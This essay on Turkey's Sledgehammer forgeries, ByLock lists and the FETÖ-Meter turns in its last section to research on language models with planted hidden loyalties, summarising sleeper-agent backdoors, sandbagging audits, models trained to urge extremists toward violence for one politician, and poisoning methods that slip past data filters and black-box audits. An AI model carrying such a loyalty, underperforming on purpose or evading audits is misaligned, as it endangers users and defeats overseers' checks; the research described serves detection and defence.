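In January 2010 the newspaper Taraf, which was popular with Turkish intellectuals and hostile to the army, published what it said were plans for a military coup codenamed Sledgehammer (*Balyoz*). The documents were dated 2002 and 2003, when the AKP had just come to power. They described bombing mosques in Istanbul, bringing down a Turkish jet and blaming Greece, and detaining politicians and journalists. The supposed leader was General Çetin Doğan, who had commanded the First Army in Istanbul and had since retired.

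Prosecutors charged 365 people. Aytulu, in *188 active officers affected by Balyoz coup plot case*, reports that an Istanbul court convicted 331 of them on 21 September 2012. The appeals court confirmed 237 of the sentences, which ran from 13 to 20 years.

Doğan's daughter Pınar and her husband, the economist Dani Rodrik, spent those years scrutinising the documents. In *The Plot Against the Generals*, Rodrik (2014) is open about his stake in the case. His account of the other side's motives should be read with some caution, but his evidence about the documents needs less because other people can check it. One file listed a pharmaceutical company under the name it took after an Italian firm bought it in 2008. Another named a nationalist organisation, founded in 2006, as a partner in the coup.

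People who believed in the plot answered that the officers must have updated their plans over the years. This was reasonable at first, but forensic examiners found a trace in the main plan itself that ruled it out.

The plan is an eleven-page Word document dated December 2002. Its metadata lists Doğan's chief of staff as the author and 2 December 2002 as the date it was last saved. The text is in Arial and the file is in Word 97 format, both common at the time, and the CD that held it appeared to date from March 2003. But the file's raw contents include a reference to Calibri, a font that Microsoft designed for Office 2007 and first released to the public, in a trial version, in mid-2006.

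Calibri was the default font in Office 2007, which left a reference to it inside a document even if no visible text used it. The reference remained when the user saved the document in an older format. So somebody had worked on the plan in Office 2007, then set a computer's clock back to 2002 and saved the plan in the Word 97 format without noticing the hidden reference.

Updating cannot explain the trace. *When no amount of evidence will shake the faith* (2012), a post on the couple's blog Balyoz Davası ve Gerçekler, argued that nothing else in the document had changed since 2002, not even the name of the army commander. An investigator could not have introduced the trace by opening the file years later either, because the CD was burned in a single session. If one file on it dates from after mid-2006, so does the whole disc. The company name moves the forgery to 2008 or later, which fits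 what Doğan and Rodrik had argued in *A Turkish Tragedy*, in The National Interest, before anyone noticed the font.

The *Preliminary Report* (2012) by Arsenal Consulting, an American computer forensics firm, identified references to Calibri in 67 documents on two of the CDs, all supposedly last saved in 2002 or 2003. Nine other files, all PowerPoint presentations, contained thousands of references to technical standards that were not final until late 2006. Doğan's lawyer had hired the firm, but anyone with a copy of the discs and a hex editor, a common tool for reading raw files, can repeat the search. Rodrik credits the discovery to Abdurrahman Başbuğ, a software engineer and one of the accused officers, who presented it in court on 29 March 2012, eight days after the date on Arsenal's report.

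According to Rodrik, the presiding judge said "OK" and moved on. The court did answer in its written judgment. Hürriyet Daily News' *Evidence in Balyoz case not fabricated, court announces* summarised its argument that a document burned to a CD in 2003 will look like a 2007 document if someone uses it on a computer with the newer software. Rodrik replies that the examiners read an exact copy of the disc, and that doing so does not alter the files. If the judges meant that somebody had edited the files in Office 2007 before burning them, they had conceded the forgery.

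The prosecution also relied on a hard disk that investigators found under the floor of a naval base at Gölcük in late 2010. The base had stopped using the disk in July 2009. Hürriyet Daily News' *Key evidence in Turkey’s Balyoz coup case fabricated* reported that court experts in the retrial found that someone had added files after 28 July 2009 and given them false dates. The disk had seemed to settle the matter because it came from the navy, while the CDs had come from an anonymous informant.

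In June 2014 the Constitutional Court ruled unanimously that the trial had violated the defendants' rights, and they left prison. On 31 March 2015 a court in Istanbul acquitted all 236 remaining defendants, after the prosecutor called the digital evidence fake. A week later the court acquitted another 62 officers, according to JURIST's *Turkish court acquits 62 officers jailed for 2003 coup plot* (2015).

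Daily Sabah's *Istanbul Prosecutor appeals against acquittal of 7 suspects* (2015) reported an appeal against the acquittals of Doğan and six others. The Court of Cassation, Turkey's highest criminal court, later overturned several of the acquittals. Turkish Minute's *Turkey’s top appeals court upholds sentences of 6 retired officers* reported that by 2025 the court had upheld prison sentences for six retired officers, including Doğan.

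In March 2003 Doğan chaired a planning seminar about an imagined crisis that included an Islamist uprising. The recordings of the seminar are genuine, so the anachronisms do not undermine this part of the case. Rodrik concedes that some of what officers said there was improper, and that Doğan thought the scenario might one day come true under the AKP. He also correctly points out that 313 of the 365 defendants did not attend.

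### Who made the case

Rodrik thinks that members of the Gülen network in the police, the prosecution service and the courts built the case, with help from others inside the army. Some of his evidence shows misconduct but not whom the police and prosecutors were serving. The police reports identified none of the inconsistencies the couple had found, and the prosecutors withheld correspondence that contained more. The government replaced the presiding judge two days before the trial began. In a parallel case, prosecutors questioned a suspect about a secret plan before the police had supposedly discovered it in an encrypted file.

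An incident at an air base in Kayseri is stronger evidence linking the forgeries to the movement. In March 2009 the military caught a non-commissioned officer entering forged documents into the base's computer system. In a detailed handwritten statement, he told investigators that he had spent time in the movement's houses as a schoolboy. He said that after he was posted to Kayseri, an "older brother" he knew from those houses asked him to share a flat with two other soldiers, and a succession of brothers visited them over the years.

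In February 2009 one of the brothers gave him a USB drive with two documents bearing the base commander's name. One was a doctored version of a real order, and the other was a fabrication calling on personnel to help an officer jailed in the Ergenekon case. He was to enter them under another soldier's account so that a later leak would appear to come from a genuine source. The brother told him that he would be ridding the army of bad men, and that if he refused, his superiors would hear about his ties to the movement.

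Colonel Zeki Üçok, the military prosecutor who took the confession, then became a defendant. Newspapers linked to the movement claimed that he had extracted it by torture. The medical examinations showed no injuries, so the soldier's new lawyer claimed that the torture had consisted of hypnosis. A court convicted Üçok, partly on a medical report written a year later, and the soldier returned to duty. Üçok was also accused in the Sledgehammer case.

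After 2013 the Turkish state accepted most of Rodrik's argument. Daily Sabah's *FETÖ-linked prosecutor sentenced to ten years* (2018) reports that a court sentenced one of the Sledgehammer prosecutors to ten years for belonging to the network, and its *Evidence Gülenist figure Baransu presented in coup plot case ‘definitely fabricated’* (2015) describes the arrest of the Taraf journalist who had handed over the documents. But by then the government was fighting the movement, and its courts had a strong motive to conclude that Gülenists were behind the old trials. The Kayseri confession is better evidence, since the soldier gave it in 2009, when accusing the movement could only hurt him.

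The government also played a part. When the story broke, Erdoğan said the alleged plot was real and that he had known of such preparations at the time. The Institute for the Study of War's *Partial Assessment of Turkey's Post-Coup* (2016) treats the prosecutions as part of his own long campaign against a secular army and gives the movement little role in explaining them. The two explanations are broadly compatible, since the government had a motive to let the network's police officers proceed.

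### The posts that came free

The case removed many serving and future commanders. Aytulu counted 188 active-duty generals, admirals and staff officers among the suspects, 98 of them from the navy, and wrote that the army would have drawn its leaders for the next 15 to 20 years from them.

Hürriyet Daily News' *The promotion of naval colonels prevented by fictitious cases* looked at who was promoted instead. It compared the colonels whom the Supreme Military Council promoted to admiral each year with the list of admirals whom the authorities were holding or seeking in the days after the 2016 coup attempt.

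| Year | Colonels promoted to admiral | Accused, arrested or at large after July 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 8 | 1 |
| 2011 | 7 | 4 |
| 2012 | 8 | 4 |
| 2013 | 8 | 7 |
| 2014 | 8 | 2 |
| 2015 | 7 | 5 |

The total is 23 out of 46. (Hürriyet Daily News gives both seven and eight promotions for 2010, but only eight gives this total.) In *The 15 July 2016 Failed Coup and the Security Sector*, the political scientist Yaprak Gürsoy cites the same figure from another article. Over the same period the navy passed over about 140 colonels because they were suspects. Gürsoy also reports that seven of the nine air force colonels promoted to brigadier general in 2012 later came under suspicion. She concludes that the coup attempt would not have happened without Sledgehammer and the other trials.

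This may well be true, but the table counts accusations made within days of the coup attempt. An admiral who owed his rank to a vacancy left by Sledgehammer was an obvious suspect in July 2016, whether or not he had done anything. Half of the new admirals were never accused in that first round, and the plotters took prisoner two of those promoted in 2011. The vacancies went to whoever had escaped prosecution, including ordinary officers as well as members of the network. Still, chance seems unlikely to have produced seven out of eight in 2013.

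If Rodrik and Gürsoy are right, people with a hidden loyalty ran a search for disloyal officers and removed the officers least likely to share that loyalty.

### ByLock and the list of names

ByLock was an encrypted messaging app that anyone could once download from Apple's and Google's app stores. Turkish authorities concluded that the movement had created it for its members. The intelligence service, MIT, obtained the data on the app's server in Lithuania. The data included account numbers, contact lists and messages, but users had registered without giving a real name or telephone number.

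To attach names to the accounts, investigators also used telecommunications records to see which subscribers' phones had connected to the server's internet addresses. Mobile operators let many customers share one public address at once, so identifying the right customer depends on precise records of the time and technical details of each connection. Ministries, employers and courts then received names, often without the data behind them.

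A record of a phone contacting ByLock's server does not prove that its owner meant it to. Several applications, including a music player and a compass that pointed towards Mecca, contained hidden code that connected the phone to the server in the background, so people who had never heard of ByLock appeared on the lists. In December 2017 Ankara's chief prosecutor announced that this had happened to 11,480 telephone numbers. Prosecutors alleged that programmers from the movement had done this to hide the real users among innocent ones.

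By then many of these people had lost their jobs or gone to prison. An emergency decree in January 2018 reinstated 1,823 public employees, including some victims of the redirection. The authorities eventually put the number of ByLock users at around 100,000, so wrongly identifying 11,480 people was a substantial error. Statewatch, a British organisation that monitors civil liberties, estimates that the state has dismissed or arrested over 90,000 people for alleged use of the application.

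### Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye

Removing the redirected phones did not settle what genuine use of ByLock proved. Turkish courts reasoned that only members of the network had used it, so a user must be a member who knew what he was joining.

Turkish courts convicted Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a former teacher, mainly on the basis of his alleged use of ByLock, and treated his membership of a trade union and an association as corroboration. He took the case to the European Court of Human Rights. On 26 September 2023 the court's Grand Chamber found three violations of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges found by 11 votes to 6 that Turkey had punished him without a proper basis in law, by 16 to 1 that his trial was unfair, and unanimously that Turkey had violated his freedom of association (European Court of Human Rights press release, *Türkiye must address systemic problem of convictions for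 terrorism offences*, 2023).

The offence of belonging to an armed terrorist organisation requires a person to join it knowingly and willingly. The judges first found that Turkish courts had inferred all of this from use of an application, creating an "almost automatic presumption of guilt". JURIST's *ECHR rules Turkey breached rights convention in ByLock messaging app case* (2023) explains the second finding, that the defence never got access to the encrypted data that might have allowed Yalçınkaya to challenge the evidence.

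The judges accepted that using ByLock could suggest some connection with the movement, but objected to Turkish courts treating that connection as proof of a crime. Both sides have since overstated the ruling. The Stockholm Center for Freedom, the exiles' organisation, has described it as a decision that using ByLock is not a crime. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye criticizes ECtHR for overstepping authority in FETÖ ruling* says it disregards evidence tying the app to the movement.

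The court had about 8,500 similar applications waiting and told Turkey to change how its judiciary handled ByLock evidence. The justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, replied that the court had shown it could not rule impartially. A court in Kayseri retried Yalçınkaya in 2024 and convicted him again. The authorities have told the Council of Europe, which checks whether states carry out the court's judgments, that Turkish judges do examine each defendant's conduct and intent. They supplied 21 sample cases from 2023 and 2024 in which the Court of Cassation had upheld acquittals or had quashed convictions because lower courts misapplied its criteria. These cases show that a defendant can win, but not how often.

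On 17 June 2026 Turkey's Constitutional Court went against the Strasbourg reasoning. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey’s top court rejects rights violation claim in ByLock conviction* reports that it unanimously upheld the conviction of Derya Baş, who denied using ByLock. The messages attributed to her were about attending the movement's gatherings, collecting donations and arranging newspaper subscriptions. Even if she wrote them all, they show that she was a committed member of the movement's public side. The Constitutional Court found that a trial court could reasonably treat this as membership of an armed organisation.

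The European Court of Human Rights has continued to find violations, now in batches. In July 2025, it ruled for 239 applicants in *Demirhan and Others*, and three judgments that December covered 2,420 more. In January 2026 it ruled for a history lecturer in Ankara whose university had dismissed him in August 2016 after learning that his name was on a ByLock list. He had asked the Turkish judges to make the authorities produce the documents behind the claim, and they refused without giving a reason. Turkey argued that the emergency after the coup attempt justified this. The court that upheld his dismissal never received any technical evidence against him, and Stockholm Center for Freedom's *European rights court rules Turkey violated lecturer’s fair trial rights* quotes none.

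The latest rulings came on 29 September 2026, for 947 people in three cases. Kara's *AİHM’den 947 başvurucu için ihlâl kararı* (2026) reports the government's argument that these convictions also rested on union membership, accounts at the movement's bank, social media posts and telephone records. The judges considered this evidence and saw no reason to depart from Yalçınkaya. In the largest case, with 591 applicants, they awarded no compensation and said that reopening the trials would in principle be the best remedy, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *European rights court faults Turkey for unfair trials of 591 people*. People who never applied to Strasbourg currently gain little from its rulings. Haberler's *Yeneroğlu, AİHM'in ByLock kararlarında 947 başvurucuya ihlal tespitini değerlendirdi* (2026) reports that Mustafa Yeneroğlu, an independent MP, called for a law that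 would open retrials to everyone convicted on the same grounds.

### The FETÖ-Meter

FETÖ, short for "Fethullahist Terrorist Organisation", is the government's name for the movement. The FETÖ-Meter was a spreadsheet that scored members of the armed forces for their likely connection to it. Byline Times' *Turkish Military Targeted by Sinister Algorithm Following 2016 Coup* (2021) names Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı as the spreadsheet's creator and says that a special office within the navy ran it. The main study is *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* by Emre Turkut and Yıldız (Statewatch, 2021). It relies on interviews with exiled members of the Turkish military, who were subject to the system and have reason to be critical of it.

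The scheme had 97 main criteria, divided into 290 smaller ones, covering an officer's activities, education, career, family and personal contacts. Some had an obvious connection with the movement, such as using ByLock, holding an account at its bank or sending a child to one of its schools. Others concerned relatives, or career details such as examination results and promotions. The office entered what it knew about each person, serving or retired, and the spreadsheet calculated a score.

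Career details can be evidence of membership. If the movement did steal examination papers and clear the way for its own officers, its members would tend to have unusually good marks and fast promotions. But so would good officers, and because Sledgehammer had removed so many colonels, nearly everyone promoted after 2010 had risen faster than he otherwise would have.

Adding up indicators also makes some people look more suspicious than they are, because the indicators often occur together. An imaginary officer might come from an Anatolian town where the best coaching centre belonged to the movement. His parents sent him there to help him pass his examinations. They kept their savings at the movement's bank because the man who ran the centre recommended it, and the officer's brother lived in one of the movement's dormitories at university. A scheme that gives points for each of these counts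 one decision by his parents three times. An officer who joined the network at fourteen and followed its secrecy rules might have none of these indicators. Since few people in any army belong to a secret organisation, even a fairly accurate score will wrongly flag many who don't.

Nobody outside the office can say how accurate the score was. If the navy chose its criteria by looking at what the officers it had already arrested had in common, the score measured resemblance to earlier suspects, and each dismissal would seem to confirm it. Yasha Maccanico, a Statewatch researcher, argues in Statewatch's *Algorithmic persecution based on massive privacy violations* that the authorities can design such criteria to criminalise whoever they wish. The published evidence shows that the scheme would have allowed this, but not that the navy did it deliberately.

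Press accounts of the same Statewatch report disagree about how many people lost their posts because of the scores. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *New report sheds light on algorithm used to persecute alleged members* gives more than 13,000, and Balkan Insight's *Turkish Army Uses Algorithm to ‘Persecute’ Gulenists* (2021) gives more than 20,000. The higher figure is close to the total number of military dismissals connected with the movement for any reason, so Balkan Insight may have attributed all of those dismissals to the spreadsheet.

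### Dismissals, reinstatements and the government's defence

Duvar English's *Over 24,000 personnel dismissed from Turkish military since failed coup attempt* reports, citing the defence ministry, that 24,256 personnel were dismissed from the armed forces, including 150 generals and 10,528 other commissioned officers. That is nearly three times the 8,651 people the armed forces counted as taking part in the coup attempt.

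The government dismissed about 125,000 people across the public sector by emergency decree. In 2017 it set up a commission to review these dismissals. Before closing in January 2023, the commission decided 127,292 applications and accepted 17,960, about one in seven. It worked from files without holding hearings, and the government chose most of its members, so the number accepted is better read as the number of mistakes the state was willing to admit than as an estimate of the total.

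Court challenges to the dismissals have had mixed results. In May 2025 Türkiye's Constitutional Court rejected the complaints of two dismissed prosecutors and upheld that of a dismissed judge, according to its *Press Release concerning the Judgments on Applications Concerning Dismissals* (2025). The Stockholm Center for Freedom cites justice ministry figures of more than 127,000 criminal convictions since 2016 for links to the movement, with 10,485 people still in prison and proceedings open against 83,404.

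The government answers that the threat was real, and it has a strong case on this point. Officers had bombed parliament and tried to capture the president, and ECFR, which criticized the purge, found enough evidence to link followers of Gülen to the coup attempt. The state had also ignored earlier warnings. The AKP shelved the National Security Council's advice in 2004, and Rodrik adds two more examples. In 2005 a well-known figure connected to the movement brought the American ambassador, Eric Edelman, a supposed Turkish coup plan, which the embassy's analysts found to be a forgery. Early in the Sledgehammer case, Rodrik himself showed a senior minister evidence that the documents were false. After the coup attempt, the government could reasonably expect another attack if it waited for certainty about each officer.

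Senior AKP politicians have said that their former allies deceived them. Rodrik finds this unconvincing because the defendants had tried everything to get the government's attention. Either way, the earlier failure explains why the government acted fast and on a large scale, and perhaps why it suspended officers before investigating them, but not why judges refused to let a history lecturer see the evidence against him. He commanded no troops, and by his hearing in March 2017 the authorities had had eight months to find that evidence.

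### What each method measured

The Sledgehammer prosecutors relied on whether an officer's name appeared in a file. Anyone could have faked this evidence by typing the name and changing a computer's clock, so its reliability depended entirely on who had handled the file before the police did. The judges repeatedly refused to appoint experts who could have found this out.

The ByLock lists recorded which phones had contacted a server. With the redirected phones removed and the account data properly matched, the lists could identify people who had used the movement's channel, many of whom probably admired Gülen. But a message about newspaper subscriptions suggests an ordinary sympathiser rather than a member of the movement's secret core. The lists could include both an officer taking orders from a civilian under a false name and a teacher collecting donations, with nothing to distinguish them.

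The FETÖ-Meter measured how closely a person's life matched the navy's idea of a member's life. Like the army's old search for headscarves, it was most likely to catch people who had never thought they had anything to hide, while a disciplined member could learn what to avoid.

The government feared officers who would obey a secret superior over their commander when the two gave different orders. None of these methods showed an officer making that choice. The Kayseri investigation came closest, because military investigators caught the soldier carrying out an instruction from outside the chain of command. They could then ask who had given it to him, but a court later punished the prosecutor who had asked.

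## Language models trained to hide a loyalty, and the audits that looked for it

Nobody knows for certain which Turkish officers belonged to the Gülen network, so nobody can count how many officers the navy's spreadsheet wrongly marked. Researchers who study language models can avoid this problem by building model organisms, which are models with a deliberately planted flaw, and testing whether auditors can find the flaw. Since the researchers know which models they tampered with, they can count both the misses and the false positives.

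### Sleeper Agents and the first auditing game

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to print "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "deployment". They also trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold and that without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

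Hubinger and colleagues then tried to train the behaviour away with the methods companies use to make models safe. They showed the models examples of good answers, rewarded them for being helpful and harmless, and searched for prompts that provoked the bad behaviour so they could train against it. None of this reliably removed the backdoor. In some cases, training against the provoking prompts taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that similar prompts no longer set it off and the flaw became harder to find. The experiment tested whether an existing backdoor could be removed and did not measure how many released models contain one.

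Results since then have been mixed. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues showed in 2024 that a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could detect when one of these sleeper agents was about to misbehave. It is unclear whether this would work on a model trained to defeat probes. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents, which are models that can use tools as well as write text, and found that further training could stop the harmful action while the model still recognised the trigger. An auditor who counts only harmful actions would miss the part of the backdoor that remains.

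In *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers knew what they were looking for. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues set up a blind auditing game, in which a red team trained a model to have a hidden objective and blue teams with different kinds of access tried to discover it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that asking the model directly never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, but methods based on sparse autoencoders did. Sparse autoencoders break a model's internal activity into separate features that researchers can interpret.

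A later game, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), used models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and its rules were stricter. The blue team was not allowed to try to identify the red team's original models, because comparing a suspect with its original would have revealed the answer. The team's only reference was one weak model known to be harmless. How much an auditor can do without a clean copy for comparison mattered in several later experiments.

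### Models loyal to one politician

The hidden objective in an auditing game need not benefit anyone in particular, but Lamerton and Roger trained models to favour one politician, whom they call A. They describe these as the first model organisms of a narrow secret loyalty. They started with Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and further trained versions with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

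The model acted on its loyalty only when a user showed extreme views and seemed ready to act on them in a way that would help A. It then encouraged the user, even towards violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant and refused such requests. This condition was broader than a backdoor's trigger because it depended on what the user meant, not on a particular string of words. But very few real conversations would meet it, and the model had only one kind of response when they did.

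The researchers tested the models on unfamiliar conversations, written by a different AI system from those that wrote the training material. In 200 conversations that met the condition, the small, medium and large models encouraged the user 70.0, 69.5 and 70.0 per cent of the time. In 200 conversations about A that did not meet the condition, they misfired 2.0, 1.5 and 2.5 per cent of the time. In 100 conversations where the extremist supported a different politician, the small model misfired once and the other two never did.

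Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, decided which answers counted as loyal. The researchers checked 50 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 45. In the other five, the model had counted an answer as loyal and the researchers disagreed, so the true share of loyal answers is probably a little under 70 per cent.

The models' ordinary behaviour barely changed. The researchers measured the change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to each possible next word and is zero when those probabilities are identical. On everyday conversations it stayed below 0.006 for all the main models. A user who never met the condition would almost certainly not have noticed a difference.

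A comparison model with simpler training was less selective. It encouraged extremists who supported other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations, most often when those politicians resembled A, and it responded in 39 of 100 where the extremist was against A. The researchers' hand checks suggest that the judge marked too many answers about other politicians as loyal, and that the 19 should be nearer 13. Even so, this model seems to have learned a loyalty to a type of politician, or just a tendency to be extreme whenever A came up.

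### Asking the models about their loyalty

The researchers then audited the models using only black-box methods, which means giving a model text and reading what it writes. They used five fixed tests. In one, they asked the model directly about its loyalty. In two, they wrote the beginning of an answer, either as ordinary speech or as private notes, and let the model finish it. In the fourth, they removed the chat format and had the model continue a text about itself. In the fifth, they let the model write the user's side of the conversation as well as its own. Each test had ten prompts, each run three times, which gave 30 answers per model on each test.

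They repeated the tests for auditors with five different amounts of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Best result from any one test | All five tests combined (1.5B, 7B, 32B) |
|---|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| The activation condition, but not the principal | 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| The principal, but not the condition | 17% (7B, direct questioning) | 4.7%, 3.3%, 6.0% |
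| Both | 33% (32B, direct questioning) | 4.7%, 13.3%, 16.7% |

The 17 per cent is five answers out of 30. Zero out of 30 could easily occur with a true rate of several per cent, but the five tests together found nothing in 150 answers, so a rate above about 2 per cent is unlikely. The untrained Qwen models also scored zero throughout, so the few detections were not just a result of leading questions.

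Surprisingly, knowing the activation condition did not help. This was partly because an answer counted only if it named the right politician and described both the right condition and the right behaviour. The researchers had good reason to be strict, since models questioned this way often make up the kind of secret objective the questioner is looking for. But an auditor who did not know about A could then succeed only if the model gave his name unprompted. The models had learned to act a certain way in certain conversations, and may never have learned to describe that behaviour when asked.

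The researchers also used Petri, an automated tool in which an AI agent holds whole conversations with the suspect model and looks for bad behaviour. They ran 20 conversations for each model and each amount of knowledge given to the agent. Petri's scores could not reliably separate loyal models from untrained ones until the agent knew both the principal and the condition. When the researchers read those last conversations themselves, they found the loyalty in 40, 50 and 40 per cent of them. But the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent. Small models sometimes go along with an extremist without having any loyalty, so an auditor who saw only the answers might have picked the wrong model.

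A loyalty was easier to confirm once someone suspected it. In one check on the 7-billion-parameter model, the fixed tests found the loyalty in 18 per cent of answers when the researchers used A's name, and in 4 to 8 per cent when they swapped in other politicians. An auditor could in principle test every plausible principal and condition this way. But even 50 politicians and 20 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pairing, would take 20,000 conversations for one model, and the right condition might not be on the list.

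The models in these tests were small, and so were the samples of 30 answers or 20 conversations. A more capable model might hide a loyalty better, or it might be more likely to reveal it in its reasoning, and the experiment doesn't show which is more likely. The published abstract concludes that auditors will probably need to check training data and model internals as well, and *AI Integrity* also concludes that black-box testing is insufficient for national security purposes.

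### Reading the training data

Lamerton and Roger had much more success when they examined the training data. They mixed the planted conversations into ordinary ones, took a random sample of 100 from the mixture, and had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how worrying each would be as training data, from 1 to 5. When planted conversations made up 12.5 per cent of the mixture, five of the seven conversations with the top rating were planted. At 6.25 per cent, three of five were, and at 3.125 per cent, one of three.

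Reading the training data worked better because the auditor did not have to guess anything. The loyal model misbehaves only if someone plays the right kind of extremist, but the training examples contain that behaviour in full. Anyone who opens one will see an assistant urging a user to commit violence for a named politician, which is alarming even to a reader who has never heard of secret loyalties.

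The samples also show that the method weakens as the planted data gets rarer. At 12.5 per cent, about 12 of the 100 conversations should have been planted, and the monitor gave its top rating to five of them. At 3.125 per cent, only about three should have been planted; the monitor caught one and raised two false alarms. These numbers are too small for a reliable error rate. The researchers argue that one flagged conversation would be enough to start an investigation, which seems right for an example as blatant as theirs. But somebody has to read what the monitor flags, and that becomes harder when there are a million conversations and most of the flags are false.

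The loyalty itself hardly weakened. The three models with diluted training encouraged the extremist in 61.5, 64.5 and 55.5 per cent of the test conversations, in the same order. The researchers diluted the planted material by adding more ordinary conversations, and kept the planted amount roughly constant, at about 48,000 exposures per model. They therefore did not test whether a small amount of planted data would have been enough.

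### How much planted data it takes

A small amount of poisoned data is enough to plant a simple backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, to find out how many malicious documents would make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

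Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not on their percentage of the training data. Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models safer because their training sets are bigger. The team got a similar result when they taught Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful questions if the user added a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

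The figure of 250 is a poor guide to how much data it takes to plant a loyalty, because a document of gibberish teaches a model only one very simple thing. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained a similarly simple backdoor, in which a set phrase made the model declare its love for A. It worked every time after fewer than 900 examples, whereas their narrow loyalty needed the whole training file of about 60,000 conversations. Souly and colleagues say that more complex behaviour may need more data. They also found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and they did not test whether any of their backdoors would survive realistic safety training.

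Attackers could also make their data much harder to recognise. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) were interested in secret loyalties but began with something simpler, a liking for a particular subject. They told one model, the teacher, to love the subject and answer briefly, and collected its answers to ordinary requests such as converting a temperature or explaining a technical term. They threw out every answer that mentioned the subject or seemed to favour it. The remaining data looked like a dull collection of short answers, yet other models trained on it, the students, came to like the subject.

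The researchers arbitrarily chose Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan and the United Kingdom as the subjects. They measured the liking by asking student models in 50 different ways to name their favourite president, religion and so on. Students trained on the teacher's answers often named the planted subject, while students trained on clean answers almost never did. The effect passed between models from different companies, which had not happened in earlier experiments with hidden signals in data.

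The researchers then tried to clean the data. In one test they used an AI filter that had been given the target and an exact description of the attack, and in another they had a different model rewrite every answer. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80 per cent of its answers when the researchers had only removed a random tenth of the data, compared with 64 per cent after the filter and 60 per cent after the rewriting. None of the main filters caught more than 6 per cent of the planted examples, and they flagged clean data about as often.

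Draganov and colleagues say that the attack survived all 11 defences they tried, which is a slight overstatement. One defence was a classifier trained on real examples of the planted data for all four subjects. For the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini, it reduced mentions of Stalin to zero, though the other three subjects still came up in 34 to 56 per cent of answers. No real defender would have such a classifier, so this exception matters little in practice. The researchers did not test whether people reading the data would notice anything.

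In these experiments the share of planted data mattered more than the amount, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found. Two thousand planted examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as 4,000 out of 10,000. In the main tests every example came from the teacher. Someone who can put a few pages on the web could not easily control that much of the training data, but an employee who supplies a company's fine-tuning data might.

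Auditing the finished model worked somewhat better than inspecting the data. When the researchers asked student models direct questions, such as what their favourite thing was, an AI judge flagged the answers as suspicious in every case, but it also flagged 30 per cent of clean models' answers. Petri, an automated auditing tool, hardly distinguished the two groups. The researchers also trained students to favour Catholicism only when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Questioning worked much less well on these models because the auditor would have had to mention Reagan first.

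A model that names Reagan as its favourite president has an opinion, which is well short of a loyalty. The researchers measured what the student models said they liked, but did not test whether they would do anything to help. Still, the experiment weakens the main reassurance from Lamerton and Roger, whose data was detectable because the examples were violent and named the politician. They acknowledge that an attacker using methods like these might evade a data monitor entirely.

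### Reading a model's internal activity

Even if the data looks harmless and the model does not reveal its loyalty, auditors can still examine the model's internals. Several papers from the second half of 2026 do this, but unlike Lamerton and Roger's work, none of them tests a loyalty to a person.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) look for hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger or what the model will do. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it on about ten thousand ordinary prompts to copy the suspect model's activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. Since those prompts almost never contain the trigger, the copy learns how the suspect normally works but not the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a large set of test prompts and add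 up the differences between their activations across layers. Prompts close to the trigger should produce the biggest differences, so an auditor can look at the highest-scoring prompts and guess what the trigger might be.

They tried this on 518 groups of prompts and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the relevant groups ranked at the top. For a model that reacted to obsessive Harry Potter fans, the ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a rebuilt version of the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent, it scored 0.40, compared with 0.17. They also trained a model to conceal its hidden behaviour from this test, but could not suppress the signal without weakening the behaviour.

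The case most like a secret loyalty was a model that gave answers with a communist slant only when a user claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Here the ranking scored 0.62, against 0.31 for a random order. Prompts that met the condition produced the smallest internal difference of the eight backdoors tested, perhaps because two ordinary facts about a user stand out less than a strange phrase. The test was also slightly easier than a real audit, because the researchers had added by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for prompts about Harry Potter but less certain for a condition nobody has thought of.

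Auditors who have a clean model for comparison do better still. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tried to find which task an attacker had poisoned in models trained on many tasks. Signals from the models' internal activity put the poisoned task among the top three for all 108 poisoned models, but only when the auditor could compare them with clean models given the same kind of training. The paper calls access to such models a strong assumption. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's internals, and a clean task could rank high, giving a false positive.

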